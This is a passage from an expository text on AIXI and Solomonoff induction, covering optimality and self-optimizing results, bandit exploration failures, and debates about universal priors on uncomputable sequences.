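a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m)·ξ(e_t…e_m | h, a_t…a_m).

The calculation works backwards, starting with the best final action for every history that could precede it. It then averages over the percepts that could lead to those histories, finds the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. Each later maximum is taken separately for each possible history, so the plan can respond to what the agent will have seen by then.

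In a simple example, an agent acts for two steps and chooses either a safe or a risky action at each. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 in a generous environment and 0 in a barren one. The agent gives the generous environment a weight of 0.4 and the barren one 0.6. The table compares four policies by their total reward over both steps.

| Policy | Generous (weight 0.4) | Barren (weight 0.6) | Mixture |
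|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Risky first, then risky again only if it paid | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Safe first, then risky | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Risky twice | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

An agent that considered only the next reward would choose the safe action, because its expected reward is 0.5 and the risky action's is 0.4. With two steps to go, the risky action is better because its reward reveals the environment before the second choice. An agent following the rule therefore explores without a separate bonus for curiosity. With n steps, it tries the risky action first if the generous environment has a weight above 1/(n + 1), so it is more willing to experiment when it has more steps left.

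The last column is the weighted average of the two before it. This holds in general:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν)·V(π, ν).

An agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 2 in the generous one and 1 in the barren one, an average of 1.4. The best policy in the table averages 0.3 less because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

### Best on average under its own prior

By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal mixture. Hutter at first hoped for a stronger result, and in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) he offered "strong arguments" that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment. In 2003 he presented universal optimality as an expectation that still needed a precise definition and a proof.

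The current claim is narrower. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, state that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, but not the highest reward in every environment. In the table, for example, the best policy under the mixture earns half a unit less in the barren environment than playing safe twice. Genewein and colleagues also accept that a more specialised algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

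Hutter suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as many statisticians regard the Bayesian solution to a gambling problem. This defence relies on accepting the prior. On this view, theorems comparing AIXI with an agent that knows the environment would measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge.

Two further optimality properties follow from the weighted average. AIXI is Pareto-optimal for the same reason as the mixture's predictor, so no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. In the table, "risky twice" is not Pareto-optimal, because the second policy does as well in the generous environment and better in the barren one. "Safe twice" is Pareto-optimal, although its average is lower than the second policy's.

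The stronger property is balanced Pareto optimality, which Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, introduced in 2002. Write π_ξ for the policy that maximises value under the mixture. Then for every rival π,

Σ w(ν)·(V(π_ξ, ν) − V(π, ν)) ≥ 0.

A rival policy's weighted gains can therefore never exceed its weighted losses. Switching from the second policy to "safe twice" gains 0.5 with weight 0.6 and loses 1 with weight 0.4, for a weighted net loss of 0.1.

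In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence, which they understood as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score as

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν)·V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ),

with a universal prior supplying the weights. The score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains an environment that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. A policy is balanced Pareto-optimal exactly when it has the highest possible score, and AIXI has that score by definition. AIXI is not computable, but a computable policy can come as close to its score as one likes, by storing AIXI's responses for a long enough initial period in a table. Discounting leaves too little weight on later rewards for the rest to matter much.

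Genewein and colleagues use the score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence with AIXI at its upper end. That ranking is only as informative as the weights used to compute the score. Leike and Hutter proved that the ranking depends on the choice of universal machine and that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

### The self-optimizing theorem

An agent that does best on average may still do poorly in the environment it actually faces. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward approaches the best achievable average as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if a class has a self-optimizing policy, then the policy that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing.

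To see why, suppose that a rival policy falls short of the optimum by Δ_ν in environment ν. The mixture's policy has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall is at most the rival's, Δ = Σ w(ν)·Δ_ν. Its shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by w(μ), is one term of a sum that contains no negative terms. Hence

V*(μ) − V(π_ξ, μ) ≤ Δ/w(μ).

If the rival's shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment as the lifetime grows, so does the right-hand side. In the two-step example, "safe twice" falls short by 1 in the generous environment and by 0 in the barren one, so Δ is 0.4. The bound for the barren environment is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the mixture's policy actually falls short by 0.5 there.

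This version of the theorem uses a different policy for each lifetime. With discounting, Hutter proved a result for a single policy, whose value from the present step onwards approaches the optimum. The inequality then uses the true environment's current weight, and he showed that, with probability one, this weight does not fall to zero. However, the rival must be able to do well after the particular history that the mixture's agent has produced. Since that history is hard to predict, a proof usually has to show that some policy can recover from every history.

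In some classes of environments, an agent cannot recover from a wrong first action. Hutter's "HeavenHell" example has two environments and two actions. In one environment, the first action the agent takes leads to a reward of 1 for ever if it chooses one action and 0 for ever if it chooses the other, and the two actions swap roles in the other environment. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot do well in both. Both environments are computable, so no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, and the theorem does not apply to AIXI itself.

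The theorem does apply to agents whose mixtures cover only a suitable, narrower class of environments. Hutter's examples include bandit problems, classification tasks, repeated games and sequence prediction. Each class has its own agent, which gives no weight to environments outside the class. AIXI uses one mixture for every problem, so it may act cautiously in a harmless environment because of dangers that exist only in other hypotheses.

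Hutter also considered a more lenient standard, which compares AIXI's choice at each step with what an informed agent would do after the same history, instead of comparing their total rewards. The wrong turn in "HeavenHell" then counts as one mistake, however much reward AIXI loses by it. Hutter claimed that AIXI's proportion of wrong decisions, by this standard, would tend to zero in every relevant problem. He gave no proof, and allowed that it might fail in some strange environments.

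### Where the agent can recover from bad luck

A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current observation and action. Hutter calls it ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. An ergodic process has no traps, because the agent can get from any state it has reached to every other state. A bad move wastes time but never permanently prevents the agent from reaching the best rewards.

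Hutter sketched a simple self-optimizing policy for ergodic Markov decision processes. An agent with a lifetime of m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimates the effects of its actions, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Over a million steps, it would act at random for about 10,000, or 1 per cent. The remaining error in its average reward is also of the order of 1 per cent, though both figures leave out constants that depend on the environment and may be large. By the theorem, an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of these processes also approaches the optimum.

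For a discounting agent, the effective horizon must also grow without limit. Hutter's condition is that γ_{t+1}/γ_t approaches 1, which holds for weights of 1/t² but not for geometric weights. If an agent with weights of 0.99^t spends its next 100 steps on experiments, those steps always carry about 63 per cent of the remaining weight. With weights of 1/t², they carry about 1 per cent at step 10,000 and less after that. An unlucky early result therefore need not rule out a second trial, because the reward the agent could lose by running one becomes small relative to what it could gain.

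Sequence prediction with a horizon of one step is safe for a different reason. The agent's action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess doesn't affect the rest of the sequence, so an error loses only one reward. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it, since it considers only the next reward and ignores any later punishment it mistakenly expects.

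Hutter proved that this agent makes at most about 2^K errors on a computable deterministic sequence of complexity K. The true environment rewards the correct guess and has a weight of about 2^−K. The agent therefore guesses wrongly only if the programs that predict a reward for the wrong guess have at least that much weight in total. When no reward arrives, the agent rules out all those programs. The starting weights add up to at most 1, so this can happen only about 2^K times.

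A Solomonoff predictor makes at most about K errors on the same sequence. When K is 100 bits, the agent's bound is about 10^30 errors, which is too large to be of practical use. The agent's mixture includes environments that are not prediction tasks, so the agent cannot infer from a failed guess that the opposite guess would have succeeded. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to K holds for the agent too, but said he had only weak arguments for it.

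In other tasks, an exponential number of errors is unavoidable. Suppose exactly one of 2^100 actions is rewarded, and each failure rules out only the action just tried. Whatever fixed order an agent tries them in, the rewarded action comes last in some environment. A one-step horizon is also unsuitable for most problems, because an agent that looks only one step ahead never gives up a reward now to gain more later.

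### Learning only about the actions taken

In a general environment, AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. After a history h of growing length,

V(π_ξ, ξ | h) − V(π_ξ, μ | h) → 0

with probability one in the true environment μ. This is on-policy convergence: the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value. The reason is that convergence of forecasts carries over from sequence prediction once the actions are given. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that Bayesian convergence of this kind does not require the environment to be stationary, Markov or ergodic. The agent only needs to have the true environment among its hypotheses.

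To act well, the agent also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it rejects. Hutter noted in 2003 that AIXI's choices would approach those of an informed agent if AIXI's errors about untried actions were never more than a constant multiple of its errors about the actions it takes. He also noted that this condition fails in some relevant environments.

A two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, shows the problem. The first arm always pays 0.5, and the second pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the second arm paying 1, and discounts geometrically with γ_t = 0.9^t. Pulling the first arm for ever has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the second arm once and then keeps to the better arm, it has a 5 per cent chance of a value of 1 and a 95 per cent chance of 0.45. The average is 0.4775, which is less than 0.5, so the agent pulls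 the first arm.

Pulling the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5, as both hypotheses predict, so the weights do not change. With the same weights and geometric discounting, the agent faces the same decision at every step and never tries the second arm. Its estimate of the value of its own policy, 0.5, is correct from the start. If the second arm gives a reward of 1, the agent forgoes half of the available reward forever, and no observation will correct it.

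Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. This agent declines to explore while it still gives 5 per cent of its weight to a possibility that would double its reward, because it expects to lose more reward by testing that possibility than it would gain. The same can happen after some exploration if the arms give random rewards. A few early failures on the better arm may lower its estimated value so much that the agent abandons it and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

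A growing horizon solves this particular problem. With weights of 1/t² instead of 0.9^t, the best plan is to pull the first arm for 36 steps and try the second at step 37, when losing one reward has become a small enough loss compared with the possible gain.

But this solution depends on what else the mixture contains. Suppose the agent also gives a weight of 0.06 to an environment in which pulling the second arm permanently ends all reward. The agent then weighs a loss of 0.5 per step forever, with weight 0.06, against a gain of 0.5 per step forever, with weight 0.05. No horizon is long enough to make the trial worthwhile, so the agent never pulls the arm and never learns whether the danger is real.

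## Uncomputable sequences and three betting games (2009 to 2019)

The agent that never pulls the second arm fails in a computable environment because its own choices prevent it from getting the evidence it needs. A Solomonoff predictor doesn't have this problem, since its forecasts don't affect the data. But Hutter's bounds on its mistakes assume that the source is computable, or very close to a computable one. Starting in 2009, participants in online discussions of logic and artificial intelligence argued about how much of its advantage the predictor keeps on sequences that no program can generate.

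### Berry's paradox and the first reply

In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed an objection from Abram Demski, another member of his mailing list. Demski had objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe, although an uncomputable one is at least conceivable. Wei Dai agreed and had tried to work out what a truly universal prior would look like, but then found an argument that every attempt must fail.

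The argument borrows from Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" seems to define that number in fewer than twenty words. For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3). In Donald Knuth's arrow notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. Given a definition of P, x has a short description, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a reasonable probability. P gives it almost none, so P is not universal.

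Demski asked whether the paradox depends on tying probability to description length. Wei Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. For each n, let x_n be the first object to which P gives a probability less than 1/(3↑↑↑n). A second distribution P′ gives x_n the probability 1/3^n and divides the rest in proportion to P. P dominates P′ only if it gives every object at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that P′ gives it. But P′ gives x_2 more than 800 billion times the probability that P does, and this ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′.

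Demski suspected that x was not well defined. A language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, so logicians following Alfred Tarski arrange languages in levels, each able to describe the ones below it. The phrase "the first object that P considers very improbable" seems to refer to every level at once. Wei Dai replied that for any particular P the object is well defined, at most one level above P. Specifying a universal prior therefore makes it possible to describe an object to which that prior assigns very low probability.

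Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, answered that Solomonoff's prior was meant to match any computable probability distribution someone might put over the universe, not to cover every possible universe. If a physicist comes to believe in uncomputable laws through computable reasoning, the physicist's forecasts are already among those that the mixture averages. Wei Dai at first accepted this for prediction. Demski pointed out that this argument doesn't single out Solomonoff's prior, because other uncomputable distributions dominate that prior in turn.

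Two weeks later, Wei Dai offered a counterexample. He imagined a being with a hypercomputer, a device that can calculate what no ordinary program can. The being works out the Solomonoff predictor's next guess and supplies the opposite bit. The simple rule "always guess 0" gets ahead of the predictor by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky objected that the contest should instead add up the logarithms of the players' probabilities, and by that measure no computable rival could gain more than a fixed amount on the predictor.

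Both were right about their own contest. A 2011 forum post compared the two contests with a third that fell between them, and asked whether a computable human could beat a Solomonoff predictor at each.

### Game 1: scoring the forecasts

In the first game, each player states a probability for the next bit and adds the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome to a running score. This score is log loss with the sign reversed, so the regret bound that follows from dominance applies here. The mixture never falls more than −log w(i) behind a computable rival i, where w(i) is the rival's weight in the mixture. A rival with weight 1/1024, for example, can never get more than 10 bits ahead. The bound holds on every sequence, whether the bits come from a program, a hypercomputer or a malicious opponent, and even if someone picks the rival after seeing the whole sequence.

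But the bound depends heavily on the weight. If the shortest program for a human forecaster's habits has a billion bits, under weights of 2^−K the human could lead by up to a billion bits. At one bit per round, that lead would take a billion rounds to build, so the guarantee alone puts no useful limit on the human's lead in a shorter contest.

Wei Dai's sequence shows how the mixture survives in this game. The mixture gives each arriving bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per round. A forecaster who always says 1/2 loses exactly one bit per round. Suppose this forecaster has weight 1/1024 in the mixture. The mixture's extra losses then total at most 10 bits over the infinite sequence, which forces its forecasts towards 1/2. If it gives the arriving bit probability 1/2 − δ_t at step t, the extra loss at that step is at least 2δ_t/ln 2 bits, so all the δ_t together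 add up to less than 3.5. Yudkowsky predicted in 2009 that the mixture would lean the wrong way every time, but by so little that its total extra loss would be finite.

### Game 2: betting without debt

In the second game, both players start with the same sum. In each round, they may bet any amount up to all they have on 0 or 1 at even odds.

Staking equal amounts on both sides changes nothing, so we can describe any bet as a division of all the player's money between 0 and 1. A player who puts three quarters on 1 and a quarter on 0 has in effect staked half of it on 1. If a 1 arrives, the player's money grows by half, and if a 0 arrives, it halves. In general, whatever share the player put on the arriving bit doubles and the rest is lost. Treat the shares as forecast probabilities q. Starting from one dollar, the player has

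2^n·q(x)

dollars after the n bits x, because the shares multiply together to give q(x).

A player who divides the money according to the mixture's forecasts therefore has 2^n·ξ(x) dollars, which is at least w(i) times the wealth of any rival i. (If the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than one, the player can leave the remainder unstaked and do slightly better.) A rival with weight 1/1024 can never be more than 1,024 times as rich as the player. The mixture is like an investment fund that divides its first dollar among all computable gamblers in proportion to their weights. The fund owns its share of the best gambler's winnings, however badly the others do.

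Taking logarithms turns Game 2 into Game 1, but the rival's lead in dollars has no limit. If the rival bets everything and wins 20 times in a row, it has about $1.05 million and the mixture player has at least $1,024. After 30 wins, the rival has about $1.07 billion and the mixture player at least $1.05 million. Both fortunes grow at the same rate, doubling every round, but someone who cares about dollars would prefer the rival's fortune.

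The guarantee also holds for only one way of betting. A player who used the same forecasts to maximise expected dollars would stake everything on whichever bit looked more likely, however slight the margin. This player would go bankrupt in the first round on the sequence that always contradicts the predictor.

### Game 3: a dollar on every guess

In the third game, the player cannot choose how much to bet. The player must call 0 or 1 in every round, and wins a dollar if the call is correct or loses a dollar if it is wrong. The player's balance may go below zero.

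To maximise expected winnings, a player who uses the mixture bets on the bit with the higher probability, with some fixed rule for ties. If every bit of the sequence is the opposite of the player's bet, the player loses n dollars in n rounds. Such a sequence exists because the mixture's forecasts are well-defined numbers, even though no program can compute them. The sequence cannot be computable, since a Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on a computable one. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a computable version of the same construction against computable predictors.

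For the human, the 2011 post suggested always calling 0 or always calling 1, and offered as an intuition that at least one of these would stay afloat. Dominance turns the intuition into a proof. Consider the forecaster that follows Laplace's rule: after k ones in n bits, it gives the next bit being 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these forecasts together, one finds that it gives any particular string with k ones the probability

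1/((n + 1)·C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of strings of n bits with k ones. Laplace's rule is computable, so it has some weight w in the mixture. On the contradicting sequence, the mixture gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n, because it gives each arriving bit at most 1/2. Dominance therefore requires

2^−n ≥ w/((n + 1)·C(n, k)).

If the share of ones were far from one half, C(n, k) would be too small for this to hold. A standard estimate says that C(n, k) is at most 2^n·e^(−2nd²), where d is the distance between the share of ones and 1/2. Substituting it gives d² ≤ ln((n + 1)/w)/(2n), so the share of ones tends to one half. The player who always calls 1 has a balance of 2k − n dollars, and the player who always calls 0 has the opposite balance. Neither can be further from zero than

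√(2n·ln((n + 1)/w)),

which is of the order of √(n log n). With w = 1/1024, that is about $166 after 1,000 rounds and $6,442 after a million, when the mixture's player has lost a million dollars. Since the two balances always add up to zero, one of the constant callers is at or above zero at any moment. It need not always be the same one.

The table shows the three games after 1,000 rounds of the contradicting sequence, assuming the fair-coin forecaster and Laplace's rule each have weight 1/1024.

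| Game | Player using the mixture | Simple rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1: log loss | 1,000 to 1,010 bits | Always says 1/2: 1,000 bits |
| 2: betting, starting with $1 | Between a tenth of a cent and $1 | Never bets: $1 |
| 3: forced guesses | −$1,000 | Always calls the same bit: −$166 to $166 |

The forecasts are the same in all three rows. In the first two games, a forecast slightly on the wrong side of 1/2 loses the player only a little. In the third, the player must bet a full dollar on each bit, even though its forecasts are all close to 1/2. The mixture player loses every one of these bets. By its own forecasts, its expected winnings over the whole infinite game are less than $7, since its expected gain at each step is at most 2δ_t dollars.

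### Does the loss count against the universal prior?

One participant in the 2011 discussion objected that a sequence can be built to defeat any method. This is correct for deterministic players. The information theorist Thomas Cover studied the problem in the 1960s, and *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls the result Cover's impossibility result. The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses two experts, one who always recommends A and one who always recommends B. An adversary who can predict the player's choices makes every one of them wrong. Exactly one expert errs in each round, so the better of the two errs in at most half of them. So if the best expert makes L mistakes, no deterministic player can guarantee fewer than 2L.

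So Game 3 gives no reason to prefer another deterministic method to Solomonoff's. The constant callers who beat it also do badly on some sequences, such as an endless run of the other bit. But the objection does not show that the universal mixture matches every computable rival at every task. A defender would need to show this to use the mixture for decisions without further assumptions.

The mixture still has a weaker guarantee in Game 3, because each mistake adds at least one bit to its log loss. Suppose some computable rule makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds on a sequence that may be uncomputable. A forecaster who gives the rule's guess a probability of 0.9 each time has a log loss of 469 bits. If this forecaster has weight 1/1024 in the mixture, the mixture's log loss is at most 479 bits, so it makes at most 479 mistakes. A player who follows the mixture therefore ends at least $42 ahead,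 while one who follows the rule ends $800 ahead. The guarantee disappears as the best rule's error rate approaches one half, and the contradicting sequence keeps that rate near one half.

Yudkowsky defended the universal prior by arguing that such sequences are exceptional. He asked whether a limit on errors in belief shouldn't generally also limit errors in decision, outside "devilish" environments. Hutter's loss bounds support him when the source is computable. Also, only one of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits contradicts all of a deterministic player's calls. But counting all strings equally amounts to assuming that they come from a fair coin. To say that contradicting sequences are rare among uncomputable ones in general, we need a way to weight uncomputable sources, and Wei Dai's version of Berry's paradox suggests that any such weighting will leave something out. The 2011 post raised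 this objection, and nobody in the discussion produced the prior needed to answer it.

### Randomizing the guesses

A more constructive answer is to let the player choose at random. Prediction with expert advice is the study of how well a player can do, on any sequence, compared with the best of a set of advisers. Its standard method is multiplicative weights. In Game 3, the two advisers can be "always 0" and "always 1", starting with equal weights. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of the adviser who was wrong by a fixed factor, about 0.93 for a game of 1,000 rounds, and then calls 0 or 1 with probabilities proportional to the weights.

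*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) reports that with N advisers and T rounds, the randomizing player's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best adviser's by at most √((T/2)·ln N). For two advisers and 1,000 rounds, that is 18.6 mistakes. Each mistake turns a dollar won into a dollar lost, so the expected shortfall is at most about $37. The better constant caller never finishes below zero, so the player's expected balance is at least about −$37 on any sequence, even one designed by someone who knows the method.

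Cover had already found the best possible method for two advisers. The player calls the bit that is behind with the probability that a fair random walk over the remaining rounds would overturn its deficit, counting an exact tie as half. *Operationalizing Stein's Method for Online Linear Optimization* (2026) gives his bound in units that match Game 3, √(2T/π) + 1, or about $26 for 1,000 rounds. No method can improve the leading term, because if the bits come from a fair coin, every player's expected balance is zero, while the better constant caller, chosen afterwards, is ahead by about $25 on average.

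These guarantees assume that the bits do not depend on the player's coin flips. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* allows an opponent who knows the player's probabilities in each round but not the outcome of the coin flip. An opponent who also knew the outcome could make every prediction wrong, and Cover's impossibility result would apply again.

The method extends from two advisers to any countable list, which can include every computable rule for calling bits. For such lists and any bounded loss, Hutter (2004), in *Online Prediction*, derived a regret bound that grows like the square root of the loss times the complexity of the adviser. For example, against a rule with weight 1/1024, a player who sets the penalty factor for such rules falls short by at most about $118 in 1,000 rounds. The average shortfall per round goes to zero as the game gets longer.

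Randomizing recovers most of what the player loses in Game 3, but it changes how the player decides. Someone who maximizes expected reward under a prior has no reason to toss a coin, because the expected reward of a random choice is an average of the options' expected rewards. The randomizing player still uses the universal list of hypotheses but no longer always chooses the option that looks best.

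Calling each bit at random, using the forecast probabilities, would reduce the total expected loss on the contradicting sequence to less than $7. But it would not be an adequate substitute, because on an unpredictable sequence with more ones than zeros it would do worse than always calling 1, just as random guessing did in Hutter's dice game.

### When the first choice settles everything

The 2011 discussion also produced a game in which randomizing does not help. In the first round, the player chooses x = 1 or x = −1, and the universe sets y to 1 or −1. After that, the player has no more influence and receives x times y dollars every round. Whatever probabilities the player uses for x, some value of y makes the expected income zero or negative, while a computable rival that chose x = y earns a dollar every round.

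*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves a general version of this result. Any player has some action a that it chooses first with positive probability p. The environment sets the loss to 0 in the first round. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the first action was a, and 0 otherwise. The player's expected loss grows like p times the number of rounds, while a player who had chosen another action and kept to it would have lost nothing.

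This player's regret is zero by the usual definition, which compares the player's action in each round with an alternative while holding the earlier history fixed. After the first round, no alternative makes any difference. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what the rival would have lost if it had played from the beginning and the environment had responded to its own actions. They point out that under the usual definition, a player could achieve low regret by causing the environment to assign every action the same high loss.

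Their positive result requires losses to depend only on the last m actions. The player can then repeat each action for a block of rounds much longer than m, so that most of the block shows the losses from using that action constantly. With suitable block lengths, the average policy regret per round goes to zero. In the x times y game, m is unlimited. The game resembles Hutter's "HeavenHell" example, and its difficulty does not come from uncomputability, since both possible universes have very short programs.

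Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, had earlier combined expert advice with a universal class of strategies. Their learner sees only the results of the actions it takes, yet performs, "in a certain sense", almost as well as any computable strategy, even when its actions influence the opponent. They describe worst-case convergence as very slow. Given the theorem of Arora and colleagues, this result cannot mean that the learner's total loss is always close to that of a rival who made a better irreversible choice at the start.

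### Oracles and Busy Beavers

Yudkowsky's first reply relied on the rival being computable. Wei Dai asked what would happen if a human could use uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts. One example would be a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. A human with this oracle could calculate every bit of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a certain universal machine halts when fed coin flips. To a Solomonoff predictor, the bits of Ω look like coin tosses. The human therefore gains about one bit per round without limit in Game 1, and becomes richer than the mixture player by an ever larger factor in Game 2.

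The human's advantage comes from private access to the oracle. Suppose instead that the oracle's answers appear in the data, and that each bit of Ω arrives after answers from which a program can calculate it. A computable rule then predicts part of the sequence, the bits of Ω, even though the whole sequence is uncomputable. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the rescaled universal mixture learns every such rule, so it will learn to predict Ω from the oracle's answers, although none of its hypotheses can simulate the oracle.

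Wei Dai also wanted to show that an ordinary human with no special equipment could do better. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an idealised computer with n internal states can take before it stops. It grows faster than any computable function. Someone might believe that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and learn that a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). Nobody could work out either number in practice, but a person can easily see that the bet is worth taking.

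The proof for Game 1 covers only forecasters who compute their probabilities. If players may instead submit a description, such as "the next bit is the corresponding bit of Ω", a human can state a perfect forecast without knowing which bit it predicts. The mixture includes no comparable forecast, and its regret is unbounded. A referee would need an oracle to work out the score.

When Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, Wei Dai proposed a betting game on a sequence made of BB(1) ones, then BB(2) ones, then BB(4) ones and so on, with a zero after each run. A bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever the bit is. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. The runs soon become so long that the guaranteed payments add up to far more than the 1 paid for predicting the zero at the end, so always betting on 1 is better than trying to guess where a run will stop.

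A player who maximises expected payoff under the universal mixture bets on 0 whenever its probability exceeds 2^−100. After a run of BB(2^n) ones, the probability is that high at positions with a short description in terms of the past, such as twice BB(2^n). Once n is large, the actual end of the next run has no description that short, so all these bets fail and the player loses 2^−100 each time. Each run has at most roughly 2^100 such positions, so the player loses at most about one unit per run. But there are infinitely many runs, and the human's lead grows without limit.

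This happens even though Game 1's guarantee holds on the same sequence. Spreading a little probability over many places where a zero might occur is a good policy under log loss, because a zero that was given almost no probability adds a very large loss. Here, the bets based on those probabilities cost something every time, and the payoff for finally being right is only 1.

One objection to the Busy Beaver game is that the average loss per round falls towards zero very quickly. Wei Dai responded by replacing the sequence with one in which each zero comes at the first position whose description, given the positions of the earlier zeros, needs more than 100 bits. The gaps between zeros never exceed about 2^101 rounds, so the losses continue at a small but steady rate. The new sequence has no malicious author, but it resembles the contradicting sequence because its definition puts the zeros exactly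 where the mixture gives them too low a probability to bet on.

Other participants complained that the human in these examples has an unfair advantage, knowing in advance that the sequence is built from Busy Beaver numbers. Explaining how anyone could learn this from the data is a hard problem, as Wei Dai admitted. The complaint matters if we are asking which player we should expect to do better in an unfamiliar world. But the examples still work as counterexamples to a guarantee, because "always bet on 1" is a computable strategy with a very short program. In Game 1 the mixture stays within a constant of every such strategy, including those picked with hindsight.

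Adding hypotheses that use an oracle would give a stronger mixture that could predict Ω. This mixture would itself require a stronger oracle, and Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal arguments apply again at each higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputability. A rival one level up can always construct a sequence that the mixture below fails to learn. Whether the universal mixture "always wins" in Game 1 therefore depends on the limits we set on its rivals, and computability is a natural limit for people and ordinary machines.

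### Ryabko's theorems on larger sets of rivals

The guarantee in Game 1 needs a list of rivals, each with a positive weight. In *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, Ryabko (2019) let the rivals form any set C of probability measures, possibly too large to list, and compared two situations under log loss.

In the first case, the source belongs to C, and Ryabko proved that Bayesian prediction is then nearly as good as any other method. For every predictor ρ, some mixture of countably many members of C has an expected loss that exceeds ρ's by at most 8·log n plus a smaller term, whichever member of C is the source. This holds even if C is so varied that no predictor's average error goes to zero.

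In the second case, the source may be anything, and C is only the set of predictors used for comparison. Ryabko found a set C for which some predictor's regret per step goes to zero against every member of C on all data, while every Bayesian mixture over C has regret that grows in proportion to n on some data. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) states that the worst average regret per step of any such mixture is at least c, where c > 0 is the same constant for all the mixtures.

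His example uses three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and a fixed probability p below 1/2. C contains one forecaster for each infinite sequence y of zeros and ones in which the share of ones tends to p at a certain rate. As long as the data agree with y, this forecaster gives 1 a probability of p and 0 a probability of 1 − p. After the first disagreement, it predicts 2 forever.

Suppose the data follow one of these sequences, x. The forecaster built around x loses about h(p) bits per symbol, where h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p). Every other forecaster eventually assigns probability 1 to a 2 that does not come. A mixture must therefore rely on forecasters whose sequences agree with x so far, and their combined weight shrinks as the data grow. There are about 2^(n·h(p)) typical beginnings of length n, so the correct beginning gets on average about 2^(−n·h(p)) of the prior. This shrinking weight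 adds another h(p) bits per symbol to the mixture's loss, on top of the h(p) that the right forecaster loses. With p = 0.11, the right forecaster loses about 500 bits on 1,000 symbols and the mixture loses about 1,000, which is no better than tossing a coin for each bit.

A much simpler predictor gives 1 the probability p at every step without trying to identify x, and so loses only about 500 bits. Ryabko's full construction averages this predictor with two others that handle data containing 2s. He concludes that a statistician should choose a set of models large enough to contain the source, even if that makes an average error of zero impossible, because otherwise every way of combining the models may fail.

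All of this is consistent with the guarantee in Game 1. The computable forecasters form a countable list, so the mixture can give each a positive weight w(i), and its regret against that forecaster never exceeds the constant −log w(i). Ryabko notes that the same holds for every countable set. His set is uncountable, and no prior can give positive weight to more than countably many individual members. For the rest, −log w(i) is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Most forecasters in his set are also uncomputable, since each has an infinite sequence built into it. The simple predictor that gives 1 the probability p is computable whenever p is. Solomonoff's mixture then includes it, and loses at most a constant more than that predictor on Ryabko's sequences.

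## Why a universal-prior agent can stop exploring (2010 to 2017)

The bandit agent that never pulls the second arm had only a few hypotheses, and their weights made the point easy to see. AIXI considers every computable environment, and according to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in each of them. In 2010, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved this conjecture false.

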